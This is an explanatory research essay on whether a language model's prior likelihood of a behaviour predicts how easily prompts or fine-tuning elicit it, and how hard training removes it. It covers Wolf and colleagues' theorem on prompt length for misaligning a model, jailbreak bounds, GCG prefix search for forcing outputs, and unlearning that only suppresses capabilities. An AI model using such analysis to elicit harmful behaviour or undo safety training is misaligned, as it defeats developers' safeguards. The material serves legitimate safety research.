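# Prior likelihood and the ease of eliciting or removing a language model's behaviour

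## What likelihood, elicitation and removal mean

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Some continuations are ones its developers don't want it to produce, such as help with a weapon or a confident falsehood. In most contexts these have a low but nonzero probability. Developers and testers therefore want to know how much effort it would take to elicit such a behaviour, and how much training it would take to remove it. They can't learn this just by observing the model's default behaviour. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) cites numerous cases in which people elicited a hidden capability, sometimes long after the model's release.

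Prior likelihood is the probability a model gives an output or behaviour before anyone makes a special effort to elicit it. The elicitation hypothesis is that more likely behaviours are easier to elicit, and the removal hypothesis is that they are harder to train away. If both were true, a tester could use a behaviour's prior likelihood to estimate both the risk that it will be elicited and the risk that it will survive attempts to remove it.

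Both sound close to truisms. They aren't, because "likely", "easy" and "removed" each stand for several quantities, and those quantities can come apart.

### Tokens, sampling and training

A model works on tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given the text so far (the context), it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate an answer, software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time.

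The probability of a whole string is a product. For a string s of N tokens after a prompt x,

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × P(s_N | x, all earlier tokens of s).

A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. Nearly all of these are below one, so the product shrinks exponentially with length (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*).

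Pretraining produces a base model by setting the weights, the numbers that determine the model's outputs, so that it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. Developers then train the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller dataset, and anyone who has the weights can do it. A behaviour can be common in a base model but rare in its instruction-tuned version, so a prior likelihood is hard to interpret without knowing which model it describes.

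### Perplexity

The usual summary of how well a model predicts a text is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × log P(s | x) ) = P(s | x)^(−1/N).

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets a perplexity of k as meaning that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely tokens at each step. Low perplexity means that the text is unsurprising, but it doesn't imply that the model is likely to produce that text.

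A text of 20 tokens with perplexity 2 has probability 2⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶. A text of 200 tokens with perplexity 1.5 is more predictable per token, but its probability is 1.5⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁶, so in practice nobody will ever sample that exact text. The behaviour it shows may still be common, because a behaviour's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that show it. If 10³⁴ different texts showed the behaviour, each with about the same probability, it would appear in about 6% of answers. A 200-token text has that many variants if each token has, on average, about 1.5 interchangeable choices.

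Averaging can also hide a single very unlikely token. Suppose a model gives 999 tokens of a text a probability of 0.999 each and the remaining token a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is about 1.015, close to the minimum of 1, yet the model will almost never produce the text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about copying strings of bits, for a broad class of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. If such a model copies arbitrarily long prefixes of some bitstring correctly and with near-certainty, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly even though the perplexity of the right answer is arbitrarily close to the minimum, because one wrong bit barely affects the average over a long string. Whether a model produces a harmful behaviour may also depend on only a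 token or two, such as those at the start of an answer that determine whether it complies or refuses.

### Five things people call the prior

The narrowest measure of a behaviour's likelihood is the probability of one string after one prompt. A single pass through the model gives it exactly, but it depends on wording. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, showed that string probabilities can therefore badly understate what a model can do on multiple-choice questions. Asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", leaving little for the listed answer, "whirlpool bath". Holtzman and colleagues divided each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in, which corrects for how rare the phrase is. On one set of science questions, this raised the accuracy of the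 largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0% with no change to the model.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a broader quantity, the elicitation probability, as the probability that an output sampled from one fixed query x shows the behaviour. It is the sum of P(s | x) over every string s that shows the behaviour. Nobody can list all those strings, so researchers usually sample many answers and count the share that show it. For requests about dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues compared substitutes that need less computation. The probability of one specific sentence takes a single pass through the model to compute, but it misses the same instructions in another word order. The probability of one key word within that sentence is higher, but it matters only if an attacker can write the start of the answer.

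Estimating an elicitation probability by counting answers also requires a rule for what counts, and mistakes in applying that rule can make the estimate wrong. Farquhar and colleagues had a second language model group sampled answers by meaning, then measured how widely the meanings varied. This picked out wrong answers better than variation in exact wording did, scoring 0.790 against 0.691 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the method mistakenly treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question where the difference hardly mattered.

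One can also average the probability over many queries, but the result depends on the chosen distribution of queries as much as on the model. An average of one in 10,000 could mean that every query fails once in 10,000 tries, or that one query in 10,000 fails every time. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, work at temperature zero, where a given input either produces the output or does not, so the probability comes entirely from the random choice of input. They warn that rare bad inputs can become much more common when the distribution shifts, especially if an adversary picks the shift.

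Prior odds compare a behaviour, persona or task with its alternative. The notion suits accounts such as Anthropic's *persona selection model*, on which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and the familiar assistant is one of them. (Anthropic is confident that this is an important part of how assistants behave, and less confident that it is the whole explanation.) Text in the prompt then acts as evidence for one character over another. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the standard Bayesian form:

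log posterior odds = log prior odds + log of how much better the evidence fits the behaviour than its alternative.

If each example in the prompt doubled the odds, a behaviour with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 would need about 10 examples to reach even odds, and one with prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 would need about 20. Prior odds apply to a hypothesis about which character or task the text involves, so they may differ from the frequency of any particular output.

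Finally, some studies use how often a fact or phrase appears in the training data, for instance to predict how hard it is to unlearn. Frequency is indirect evidence about the model's probabilities. The model may assign a probability near 1 to a phrase that appeared only a few times, given the right opening words. Holtzman and colleagues also note that models learn what people are likely to write, which can differ from what is plausible.

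### Where the link is arithmetic

In one case the elicitation hypothesis is simply true. Fix the model, the query and the temperature, and let p be the elicitation probability. If the draws are independent, the expected number needed to see the behaviour is 1/p. The chance that n draws all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one hit in n draws = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p = 10⁻⁴, the behaviour first appears after 10,000 draws on average. Making 10,000 draws gives a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of seeing it at least once, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000 draws. A tester who sees no hits in 10,000 draws can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3 in 10,000.

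The formula does not hold if p is replaced by an average over queries. In the earlier model, one query in 10,000 always fails and the rest never do. The average is again 10⁻⁴, but 10,000 draws from a randomly chosen query now produce at least one failure 0.01% of the time, instead of 63%.

Real sets of queries lie between these extremes. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attempts on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. For each item, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over items, it usually shrank much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. They traced the difference to a small fraction of items with extremely low success probabilities, which account for most of the remaining failures as attempts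 increase. Llama 3 8B was an exception on the harmful requests because every request succeeded within the sampling budget, leaving no hard items to slow the average decline.

### Counting the effort of elicitation

Once people may change the prompt or the weights, 1/p no longer sets the price, and researchers count effort in other units:

- samples drawn from a fixed query;
- tokens in the prompt, where the work of finding a good prompt is a separate cost;
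- worked examples placed in the prompt;
- tokens at the start of the answer that the experimenter writes for the model;
- training examples, training steps, or the number of weights that training may change;
- bits of information that the model takes in from the training data.

These do not convert into one another at any fixed rate. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring its reasoning performance close to that of the same model after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model opens with such a cue once in 10,000 answers and then reasons well 60% of the time. Finding one good answer that starts this way would take about 17,000 samples on average, but fewer than two if the two tokens were supplied. Either the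 low probability given the prompt alone or the high probability given the prompt and the cue could be called the behaviour's prior likelihood.

Fine-tuning can also require only a small change to the model. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters (weights) recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, which is still very few for a model with billions.

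Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use a count in bits to separate eliciting a capability the model already has from teaching it a new one. They add up the negative log-probability of each training answer, measured just before the model trains on it, and subtract the total the finished model would score on the same number of fresh examples. The difference is the information that training moved from the data into the weights and that also helps on new cases. Random labels give a result near zero because they contain nothing general to learn.

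Applying the measure, *Bits That Count* found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases a few bits from a single example. The argument risks circularity if "the model already had it" just means "it took little information to produce", because the elicitation hypothesis would then be true by definition. *Bits That Count* partly addresses this problem with controlled experiments that tie the pattern to whether the model had relevant prior knowledge. But prior knowledge is not the same as prior likelihood. Donoway and colleagues stress that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning, so two behaviours with the same observed rate, even zero, may take enormously different amounts of information to elicit.

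### Counting the effort of removal

The obvious measure of removal, the number of training steps needed to push a behaviour below some rate on a set of test prompts, captures only suppression. Erasure is the stronger claim that the behaviour cannot be recovered, and the usual test is to fine-tune the model on the unwanted material and count the steps until the behaviour returns. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, puts a middle level between the two, at which the internal representation of the knowledge is weaker but partial recovery remains possible. It classes most gradient-based unlearning methods as suppression.

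In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show how much suppressing a capability can differ from erasing it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities, on both Korean and English text, until the two nearly matched. The bilingual model's outputs no longer showed any knowledge of Korean. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one relearned it much faster than the English-only one learned it. A freshly initialised model that had copied the same outputs learned Korean at about the same pace as the English-only model. Models with nearly equal prior likelihoods, even on the text in question, can therefore need very different amounts of fine-tuning to restore a capability.

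Methods can rank in opposite orders on the two counts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared three unlearning methods, and SCRUB, which suppressed the target words earliest, was substantially more vulnerable to relearning than the other two. The relearning data also mattered. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, fine-tuning on harmless text about the same topic restored none of the forgotten words, while harmless text with similar sentence structure restored them in a few updates.

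Part of the reason may be that unlearning removes a text's exact wording before it removes knowledge of the content. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) moved step by step along a straight line from a model's original weights to its unlearned ones. Verbatim reproduction of the target text fell first, and the ability to answer questions about its content fell later. A test that checks only for exact wording would therefore indicate success while the model could still answer questions about the text.

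### What would count for or against each hypothesis

Repeated sampling of a fixed query cannot support the elicitation hypothesis, because likelier behaviours are guaranteed to need fewer draws on average. Support has to come from cases where the prompt or the weights change. Researchers would measure prior likelihood beforehand in a stated context, hold the kind of effort fixed, and find that likelier behaviours take less of it. The size of the effect matters too. In the doubling example, making the prior odds a thousand times worse added ten examples to the prompt, whereas making p a thousand times smaller multiplies the number of draws by a thousand. If effort grew as slowly as it does in the doubling example, the hypothesis would be true but not very reassuring, because rare behaviours would still be practical to elicit. Evidence against it would be behaviours of equal prior likelihood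 that differ by orders of magnitude in the effort they take, or very unlikely behaviours that take as little effort as common ones.

Evidence that likelier behaviours take more training to suppress, or return after less relearning, would support the removal hypothesis. No relation, or the reverse one, would count against it. A study could easily support the hypothesis for suppression and refute it for erasure. Comparisons should also account for how common each behaviour is before training. To get a behaviour below one in 1,000, training has to lower the natural logarithm of its odds by 9.1 if it starts at a rate of 90%, but by only 2.3 if it starts at 1%. If every training step lowered the log-odds by the same amount, the more common behaviour would take about four times as many steps just because it started further from the target. Comparing how far each step moves the two behaviours, and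 whether they come back equally fast once both are equally rare, is more informative.

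## A theorem linking prompt length to a behaviour's prior weight

An attacker who can write the prompt has more options than sampling the same query repeatedly. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) derives a bound on how long a prompt such an attacker needs. It treats a model as a blend of two text generators, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. Prior likelihood here means the ill-behaved generator's weight in the blend before any prompt. The lower that weight, the longer the prompt that is guaranteed to bring out the ill-behaved generator, but the length grows only with the logarithm of one over the weight. Ease of elicitation is measured by the number of sentences in the prompt, which leaves out the work of finding them.

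### The mixture

Let P(s) be the probability that the unprompted model gives to a text s. Wolf and colleagues write it as

P(s) = w × P₋(s) + (1 − w) × P₊(s),

where P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ the well-behaved one, and w the weight of P₋ (α in their notation). It is as if the model first drew an author, P₋ with probability w, and that author then wrote the whole text. Because one author writes everything, the earlier sentences are evidence about what the later ones will be like.

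A scoring function B rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and a model's expected score is the average rating of the next sentence it would write. P₋ must have an expected score of at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt. The weight w is closer to prior odds than to the probability of eliciting bad behaviour, because P₊ may also write a bad sentence occasionally and any actual question already changes the weights.

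The two components also have to differ enough. P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊ if, after any number of sentences drawn from P₋, the next sentence drawn from P₋ satisfies

average of log [ P₋(next | text so far) / P₊(next | text so far) ] > β.

The left side is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The inequality means that each further sentence adds, on average, more than β units of evidence that the text came from P₋. The logarithms are natural, so 0.69 units of evidence doubles the odds.

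### Why the length grows with the logarithm

After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the new odds between the components:

odds of P₋ after s = w/(1 − w) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Suppose the prompt s consists of n sentences drawn from P₋. Since probabilities multiply along a text, the log of the ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s) is a sum with one term per sentence. Each term averages more than β, so the sum averages more than nβ. At least one prompt must have a sum at least as large as the average, so its ratio exceeds e^(nβ).

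With that prompt, the weight remaining on P₊ is less than (1/w) × e^(−nβ). Scores run from −1 to +1, so this remainder can move the expected score by at most twice its own size. To keep the shift below some small ε, it is enough that

(2/w) × e^(−nβ) < ε, or n > (1/β) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 2).

Wolf and colleagues use a slightly looser constant. Their Theorem 1 runs as follows, with w for their α. Let γ be in [−1, 0), and let the behaviour B be w, β, γ-negatively-distinguishable in the unprompted model P. This means that P splits as above with w > 0, that P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊, and that P₋ has an expected score of at most γ after every prompt. Then P is γ-prompt-misalignable with respect to B: for any ε > 0, some prompt brings the model's expected score below γ + ε. The prompt length is

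(1/β) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, making w ten thousand times smaller, from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, only triples log(1/w), from 4.6 to 13.8. The other two terms stay at 2.3 and 1.4, so the total rises from 8.3 to 17.5 sentences. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, but at β = 1, w would have to be below about 10⁻⁴³³ before the guaranteed length passed 1,000 sentences.

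### What the bound implies about likelihood and effort

The formula gives an upper bound on the prompt length needed, so a much shorter prompt may also work. It therefore doesn't prove the elicitation hypothesis, which also requires unlikely behaviours to take more effort. The mixture does give a lower bound if we also assume that no sentence can add more than M to the log-odds. Reaching even odds then takes at least log((1 − w)/w)/M sentences. But if a single sentence can add a lot to the log-odds, M is large and this lower bound is small.

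Distinguishability matters as much as prior weight. A behaviour with weight w = 10⁻⁶ and distinguishability β = 3 has a guaranteed length of 5.8 sentences, shorter than the 8.3 sentences for a behaviour with w = 10⁻² and β = 1. Ranking behaviours by prior weight is therefore reliable only when they are about equally distinguishable.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) concludes that strong alignment is effectively irreversible when the context can move the model only a little, which sounds like the opposite of Wolf and colleagues' result. The paper measures how far, in KL divergence, a context must move a model to reverse its preferred choice between two options. This shift rises steeply as the baseline probability of the preferred option nears one. Yet, like the prompt length in the theorem, it grows logarithmically in the inverse of the other option's probability. Reaching even odds takes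 a divergence of 1.6 when the other option starts at 10⁻² and 6.2 when it starts at 10⁻⁶. The conclusions differ because *Behavioural feasible set* fixes how far context can move the model, while Wolf and colleagues assume that every added sentence moves it further.

### When the mixture fails

Any distribution can be written as a mixture in many ways, so the formula for P doesn't restrict the model by itself. The strong assumption is that one component stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest. A model that writes each sentence independently, with a 1% chance of a bad one, misbehaves with positive probability, but no prompt can change the rate. The theorem doesn't apply to this model. The probability of n bad sentences in a row is 0.01ⁿ, so a component that wrote only bad sentences could have a weight of at most 0.01ⁿ for every n, which means its weight would have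 to be zero. The abstract's claim about "any behavior that has a finite probability" is therefore too broad unless the behaviour belongs to a persistent component.

Real models do adapt to context, and Wolf and colleagues offer some evidence that they separate good and bad behaviour internally. A simple classifier using the internal representations of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model distinguished desired from undesired statements with 95% accuracy on average across 100 behaviours. This shows that the model represents the difference, but it is weaker evidence that the model's output probabilities are a mixture of two persistent components, one good and one bad.

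The logarithmic growth also depends on each sentence adding about the same amount of evidence. Wolf and colleagues show that a suitable prompt still exists if the evidence per sentence shrinks like β/n^η, with η below 1. The length then grows like the logarithm raised to the power 1/(1 − η). At η = ½, the fall in w from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ would multiply the part of the length that depends on w by nine. If the evidence shrank as fast as 1/n, which their result doesn't cover, the total evidence would grow only like log n, and the length would grow as a power of 1/w instead of logarithmically.

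Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, refine the condition for an ideal Bayesian predictor, which weighs the possible tasks exactly as the evidence warrants. If the target is a single task with positive prior weight, a long enough text prompt can make the predictor nearly optimal on it. If the target is a mixture of tasks, there may be no such prompt, even when every task in the mixture has positive prior weight. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases, then tried to adapt them to a half-and-half mixture of a coin with bias 0.2 and one with bias 0.8. Prompting failed because more flips push the predictor towards one particular bias, and a balanced run of heads and tails suggests a fair coin. Changing the networks' weights could adapt them to the mixture.

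*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that text prompts of polynomial length cannot make a fixed transformer solve every task with arbitrarily small error. This result is compatible with Theorem 1, which covers only behaviours that already have a component in the model.

### Prompts and filters that push the other way

A developer can put its own text in front of the user's, such as a system message asking for safe answers. In the mixture picture, this text is evidence for P₊ that the attacker has to outweigh. Wolf and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that the guaranteed length then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the developer's text. Those assumptions include an upper limit β′ on how strongly each sentence of that text favours P₊, and a limit on how much the evidence varies. With the values they estimated for one behaviour, a ten-sentence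 system message would add about 20 sentences to the guaranteed length, at 90% confidence, but couldn't rule the behaviour out.

In a conversation, the model's own replies have the same effect. A refusal stays in the context and counts as evidence for P₊, so an attacker who starts with too little text has to write more in total than one who puts it all in one prompt.

Sampling n answers and showing only the best-scoring one adds just log n inside the bracket. All n answers must now come from P₋, so the weight left on P₊ must shrink to roughly 1/n of what was acceptable before. Even with a perfect scorer, choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds only 6.9, or about seven sentences at β = 1.

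### The experiments on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract P₋ and P₊ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They fine-tuned Meta's instruction-tuned model Llama 2 13B chat on statements showing an undesired trait and used the result as P₋. They used the unchanged chat model as P₊. For the trait they label "agreeableness", they estimated β at about 20 per sentence, which would make each sentence overwhelming evidence for P₋.

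In a second experiment, they fed the chat model text generated by an ill-behaved stand-in. After each sentence of ten such prompts, they sampled 32 answers and classified each by hand from its first sentence alone. The chat model's output distribution moved towards the stand-in's over about three sentences, and its answers turned bad after a similar number of sentences. A default system message delayed this by about one sentence.

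The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the three-sentence figure came from the chat model's convergence on prompts of the same kind, not from a separately measured w. The two experiments also formatted the bad text differently. In the first format, the chat model stayed well-behaved when given the text, which is why it could serve as P₊. In the second, it started to behave badly. If the first stand-in was a component of the chat model, its weight was too small for its text to make the model behave badly at the lengths tested. The change of format apparently mattered more than the bad content, and the theorem doesn't predict which format will work.

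Wolf and colleagues also did not test the logarithm by comparing many behaviours of known weight. Their most informative comparison is between the chat model and its base model. After a single sentence, the base model gave some bad answers and the chat model gave none, but the base model's estimated β was about five times smaller. They conjecture that safety training lowers w while making the behaviour more distinguishable. If w fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰, log(1/w) would rise fivefold, and a fivefold rise in β would leave that part of the prompt length unchanged. If the conjecture is right, a behaviour could become far rarer in ordinary use without becoming much harder to elicit with the right prompt.

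### From existence to discovery

Theorem 1 proves that a prompt exists, but an attacker still has to find it. Wolf and colleagues also show that if the evidence per sentence doesn't vary too much, most sufficiently long texts drawn from P₋ will work. The length at which this is guaranteed is at least twice that in Theorem 1. Anyone who could sample from P₋ could therefore find a prompt easily, but nobody has direct access to it. Someone who trains a close stand-in for P₋ from the target model already has a model that misbehaves, and gains little from prompting the original.

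A prompt that works may also be hard to recognise. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) optimised prompts for small predictors in a toy game of repeated choices between two options with uncertain rewards. Prompts tuned on 1,000 simulated games came very close to the best achievable return, but they didn't look like clear demonstrations of the behaviour they elicited. They suggested several different strategies, and converged on the theoretically best one only when the researchers used 100,000 games.

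Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, approached existence through control theory, the mathematics of steering a system with inputs. They argue that a well-trained model can produce any meaningful sentence with some small probability, and ask when a user's inputs can make a chosen outcome almost certain. A sufficient condition is that, with the rest of the context fixed, the model's reply depends one-to-one on the user's input and every reply is attainable. The prior likelihood of the reply then has no effect on whether the user can reach it. But their case that real models meet the condition rests on a postulate about how models map meanings to meanings, which they call the "most fragile element" of their analysis and say nobody can yet test at the necessary scale. They also point out that the designer can steer too, for instance by intervening before a conversation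 reaches a forbidden region. (Whether a few tokens can force a particular next token is a narrower question, and an easier one to test.)

### Whether training can bring the weight to zero

At w = 0 the bound is infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Models compute probabilities in a way that makes every string's probability positive, so a developer can't train the probability of a harmful text to exactly zero. But w could still be zero, because a string can have positive probability without coming from a persistent component.

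Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, take it as an assumption that safety training leaves harmful answers possible. They do without the two authors and divide the prompt instead, into a harmful concept and the query wrapped around it. The attacker may change only the query, and succeeds if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a chosen threshold. If the attacker can shift the distribution over answers by up to a distance ε, the chance that a jailbreak exists is at least

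1 − C × (1 − Φ(a)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a rises with ε and with the number of harmful answers relative to safe ones. C measures how tightly training has concentrated the model's possible distributions in the safest region. Prompt length doesn't appear in the bound, which depends on the number of different harmful answers as well as their probability. If training concentrates the distributions tightly enough, C becomes so large that the bound drops below zero and guarantees nothing, so the word "unavoidable" in the theorem's title is too strong.

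Su and colleagues trace the surviving harmful answers partly to a penalty in standard safety training that keeps the new model close to the old one. They changed the penalty so that, on harmful requests, the new model stayed close to how the old model answers when a safety instruction precedes the request. Average attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of tests, fell only from 42.0% to 37.0%.

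Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that training which only rescales probabilities can never delete an output, because a positive probability times a positive factor is still positive. They put filters of increasing strength around a range of current models, and in every case the measured rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence for a floor because they labelled answers as harmful by keyword, and harmless answers containing the keywords would also keep the measured rate above zero.

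Even a prior weight of zero might not prevent a behaviour from being elicited if similar behaviours remain. In the coin experiments, Genewein and colleagues note that a bias absent from training doesn't count as a truly new task, because the network has learned similar ones. They also found that tuned numerical inputs, which don't correspond to any text, could make even untrained networks predict well. An untrained network has learned no tasks to assign a prior weight to, so this kind of elicitation must depend on something else.

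## Whether short prompts can force unlikely outputs

Wolf and colleagues proved that, in their mixture model, there is a prompt that brings out the bad component. Other researchers have looked for such prompts directly, choosing an output in advance and using a search program to adjust the prompt until the model produces it. The most direct test covers single tokens. Prior likelihood is the probability the model gives a token as the continuation of a passage, and difficulty of elicitation is the number of extra tokens needed to make that token the model's top choice. Likely tokens were much easier to force than unlikely ones, but nearly half of the unlikely ones took ten extra tokens or fewer.

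### Reachability

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) takes its terms from control theory, as Soatto and colleagues do. The experimenter puts up to k tokens in front of a fixed passage x₀, and the model then continues at temperature zero. An output y is reachable from x₀ with k tokens if some choice of those tokens makes the model output y. The reachable set Rᵏ(x₀) contains all such outputs.

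Because a model rarely reaches every target, they also define a statistical version. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset of passages and targets if

P( y is not in Rᵏ(x₀) ) ≤ ε.

If a model is 10-0.03 controllable, ten prompt tokens are enough to reach at least 97% of the targets. A single-token target counts as reached if it is the most probable next token, even if ordinary sampling would produce it only 10% of the time.

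The passages were 8 to 32 tokens long and came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For prefixes of one to three tokens, the search worked backwards from the passage, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the one that helped most. If that failed, it used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) to look for prefixes of 4, 6, 8 and then 10 tokens. GCG starts from random tokens and repeatedly swaps one for a more promising alternative. Bhargava and colleagues ran this search on three base models and three sets of targets. The table shows the share of targets reached with at most ten tokens.

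| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in Wikitext | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest next tokens | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46.43% | not tested | not tested |

The Wikitext row is based on 5,000 passage-target pairs for each smaller model and 500 for Falcon-40b. The evenly drawn row is based on only 616 pairs.

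Success clearly falls as the targets become less likely. But among the uniformly sampled targets that the search did reach, Bhargava and colleagues found almost no relationship between a token's prior rank and the length of the prefix it needed. Prefixes of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary the most likely. Prior log-probability also predicted prefix length poorly, except that targets above a certain probability never needed a long prefix.

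### Why likelihood predicted success but not length

These findings compare different tokens, so they do not necessarily conflict. The success rates compare likely tokens with unlikely ones, while the plot of rank against length compares unlikely tokens with one another. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so 616 targets drawn evenly from it would include, on average, fewer than one of the 75 likeliest. Among unlikely tokens, the difference between the 10,000th and the 50,000th rank may not matter much.

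Dropping the failures also hides part of the relationship between likelihood and prefix length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that likely tokens need from 1 to 10 prefix tokens, spread evenly, and unlikely ones need from 1 to 20. The averages are 5.5 and 10.5. A search that stops at 10 reaches all the likely tokens and half the unlikely ones, and the average length among those it reaches is 5.5 in both groups. A plot of only the successes would therefore show no dependence on likelihood, even though the example assumes one.

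Keeping each failure in the data as "more than ten" fixes this. The median evenly drawn target then needs more than ten tokens, because the search reached fewer than half of these targets, while the median target from the top 75 needs ten or fewer. So likelihood does predict prefix length, at least across this wide gap. In the Wikitext tests, each additional token cut the share of unreached targets by a roughly constant factor. That pattern may well not hold for the evenly drawn targets, but if it did, reaching 97% of them would take about 57 tokens, which is longer but still feasible.

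A failed search doesn't prove that no prefix exists. GCG ran for just 34 rounds per attempt, and the backward search is guaranteed to find the best prefix only when the prefix is a single token. If searches work less well when the target is initially very unlikely, some of the gap between 89% and 46% is due to the search rather than the model. Each success does prove that a prefix exists for its target, so the 286 successes among the evenly drawn targets show that a very low prior likelihood alone doesn't prevent a prefix from eliciting a token.

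One possible reason is that the model copies the target from the prefix. The definition allows the prefix to contain the target token, and transformers tend to repeat what is in their context, so a rare token may be almost as easy to copy as a common one. Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on steering a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. If the layer's output on the passage alone points too far away from the target output, no prefix of k tokens can correct it. The amount that a prefix can correct grows in proportion to k, and depends on the passage and the layer's weights. The target's prior probability doesn't appear in the theorem. But the theorem doesn't cover a whole model or its choice of token, so it doesn't explain which of the 616 targets failed.

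The experiment also controls only one token, and the model may write anything after it. All three models are base models from 2023, with no safety training to overcome.

### From one token to a whole string

Whole strings are harder to force with short prompts than single tokens are, whatever the model. At temperature zero, each prompt has only one continuation. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ strings of length n but fewer than Vⁿ/(V − 1) shorter prompts. If V is 50,000, at most about one string in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself. This limit doesn't apply to single tokens, since Falcon's vocabulary allows about four billion two-token prefixes for 65,536 possible targets.

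If a model reliably repeats text on request, it can also be made to output any string, however unlikely beforehand, with a prompt roughly as long as the string plus a short instruction. The average prior probability of an n-token string is V⁻ⁿ, where V is the vocabulary size, so even for random strings the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of one over the prior, as in Wolf and colleagues' bound.

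Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, measured how far below the ceiling real text falls. Their adversarial compression ratio divides the length of a string by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly. They call a training text memorised if the ratio is above one. The search starts with a five-token prompt, removes a token after each success and adds five after each failure. They applied it to Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and reported these results for the 1.4-billion-parameter version:

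- almost half of a set of famous quotations had a prompt shorter than themselves;
- so did some Wikipedia sentences from the training data, including stock phrasings that recur across the internet;
- no sentence from news articles published after training did;
- none of 100 random strings, 3 to 17 tokens long, did.

The counting argument nearly guaranteed the result for random strings, so the news sentences are more informative. Ordinary English is vastly more probable than random tokens, yet the search never found a prompt shorter than the news sentence it had to produce. It found shorter prompts only for text that the model had seen, usually many times. The yes-or-no threshold may hide a difference, though, because a ten-token sentence that needs ten prompt tokens and a ten-token random string that needs thirty both count as incompressible. Schwarzschild and colleagues also compared kinds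 of text, not measured probabilities. Their search can only overestimate the length of the shortest prompt, although replacing GCG with random search gave the same overall pattern.

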